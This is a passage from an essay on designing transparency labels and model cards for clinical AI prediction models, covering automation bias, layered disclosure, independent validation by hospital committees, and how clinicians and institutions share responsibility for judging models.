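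*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests something closer to a disclosure, telling physicians how accurate the language model is in general and showing them a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Because physicians get both together, the trial cannot show which one matters. The coloured signal also carries a risk when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians gave up correct answers much more often when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one, and a green signal might have the same effect.

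Forced reading is more practical when clinicians get few alerts. Nurses in the San Diego emergency departments received an average of 1.65 COMPOSER alerts a month, so a ten-second pause before each would take less than 20 seconds a month. For a nurse who gets 20 alerts a shift, the pauses would take more than three minutes per shift, and the nurse would probably learn to click through the text without reading it. A sensible compromise is to place one line about local performance above every prediction, and to require a response only when a clinician first uses the model or when a restriction applies to the patient.

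### Layers of detail

Nurses, doctors and hospital committees need different amounts of detail, so several designers have proposed layered labels. *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* proposes a first level that an American 11- or 12-year-old could read, with clinical and technical detail available separately. Mingels made a similar recommendation. However, the Dutch interviews could not show whether clinicians would open the second layer, and the US health department knew of nobody who had opened the source attributes.

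Designers should therefore put every fact that could change what a clinician does in the first layer. For model B, these are the age limit, the share of alerts that are right, and the difference between stated and actual risk. The AUCs, the training cohort and the intervals can go in a second layer for a committee or a curious doctor. Layering alone does not make a label clear. *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* describes a label for internet-connected household devices that has a simple first layer and a more detailed second one, and warns that people who don't know the technical terms may still find it difficult.

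### Who fills in the format and who checks it

When companies decide what to publish, they leave large gaps. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products, which earned between 6% and 61% of the available points. The documentation described the inputs and outputs of all 14 products but disclosed the source of the training data for only five. A fixed format shows such gaps as empty fields, which readers can notice more easily than an omission from a brochure.

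The developer fills in CHAI's model card, so a fixed format does not ensure that the entries are true. One company took three to four hours to complete the card, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*. That is enough time to copy out existing results but far too little to validate a model. Someone other than the developer should check the figures, preferably by running the model on the hospital's own patients. Only comparing the card with the developer's own report will reveal copying errors but not a badly designed validation.

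Small hospitals may have too few patients to test a model usefully on their own, but they could pool results with similar hospitals. Whoever tests the model has to repeat the test, since models and patients change. *AID-RT*, a model card for radiotherapy, includes a version number and a summary of changes so that users can add a newly discovered limitation or another external evaluation. A clinician needs only the date of the last test from that record, and has reason to be more cautious if it was three years ago.

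The evidence for independent checking covers the quality of the information but not how clinicians respond to it. A committee's approval could even make trust less calibrated if readers took it as permission to skip the figures, as some patients did with regulatory approval. The example therefore puts "Checked by the hospital model committee" last, below the results.

### Should clinicians have to judge models at all?

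Many of these design problems would disappear if hospitals and regulators judged the models and clinicians used the approved ones. Good evidence supports this view. Hussain and colleagues asked 32 physicians to describe the replication test they had just used to adjust their ratings, and 20 were unsure or wrong. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether they believed it came from an AI or a person. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026), a European interview study, reports that clinicians lack the training, the time and the manufacturers' information to check AI products themselves.

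Unlike an individual clinician, a committee can also obtain thousands of past records, employ a statistician, reject a poor model before anyone sees its predictions and choose an alert threshold that suits the hospital. Hussain and colleagues favour screening by regulators for similar reasons, along with better interfaces and training.

Committees need disclosure too. CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025) says they often have to work from highly technical material or marketing presentations. CHAI has an interest in promoting its card as the remedy, but in a case study it calls the card a starting point and reports that hospitals also needed to know about continuous monitoring, incident response and supplier management.

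Leaving everything to institutions is a problem because they approve a model for a population, and an approved model can still fit some patients badly. Epic's current sepsis model missed about two thirds of cases in patients younger than 34 at the Boston-area hospitals, but a hospital might reasonably keep it for the benefit of other patients. Even model A, the good one, misses 32 of every 100 patients over 85 who deteriorate. A doctor who knew only that the committee had approved the model might be too reassured by a low score.

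Where the record contains the necessary fact, software should apply the limits automatically, as supporters of central control could argue, so that no clinician has to remember them. For example, it can use a patient's recorded age to withhold model B's score at 88. But it can't account for a pregnancy that nobody has recorded or dialysis at a clinic with a separate system, and the doctor at the bedside may know about both. Clinicians also have to interpret a missing score, and Jabbour and colleagues found that many do so badly. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026) likewise calls for both independent validation across patient groups and models that can indicate when to defer to human judgement.

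The institution should therefore decide whether a model is good enough, set its threshold and limits, and keep the results up to date. Software should enforce the limits it can check from the patient's record. The clinician then only has to notice when her patient falls outside those limits for a reason the software cannot detect, and to know how often the model's alerts are right on her wards.

She can also report such patients to the committee, which would otherwise hear about them late or never. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest automating this signal by having the hospital track the share of indeterminate cases each week or month and use it as a trigger for updating the model. If the share at the district hospital rose from 10% to 25% after it opened a dialysis unit, the committee would know that the patients on the wards no longer resembled those in its last validation.
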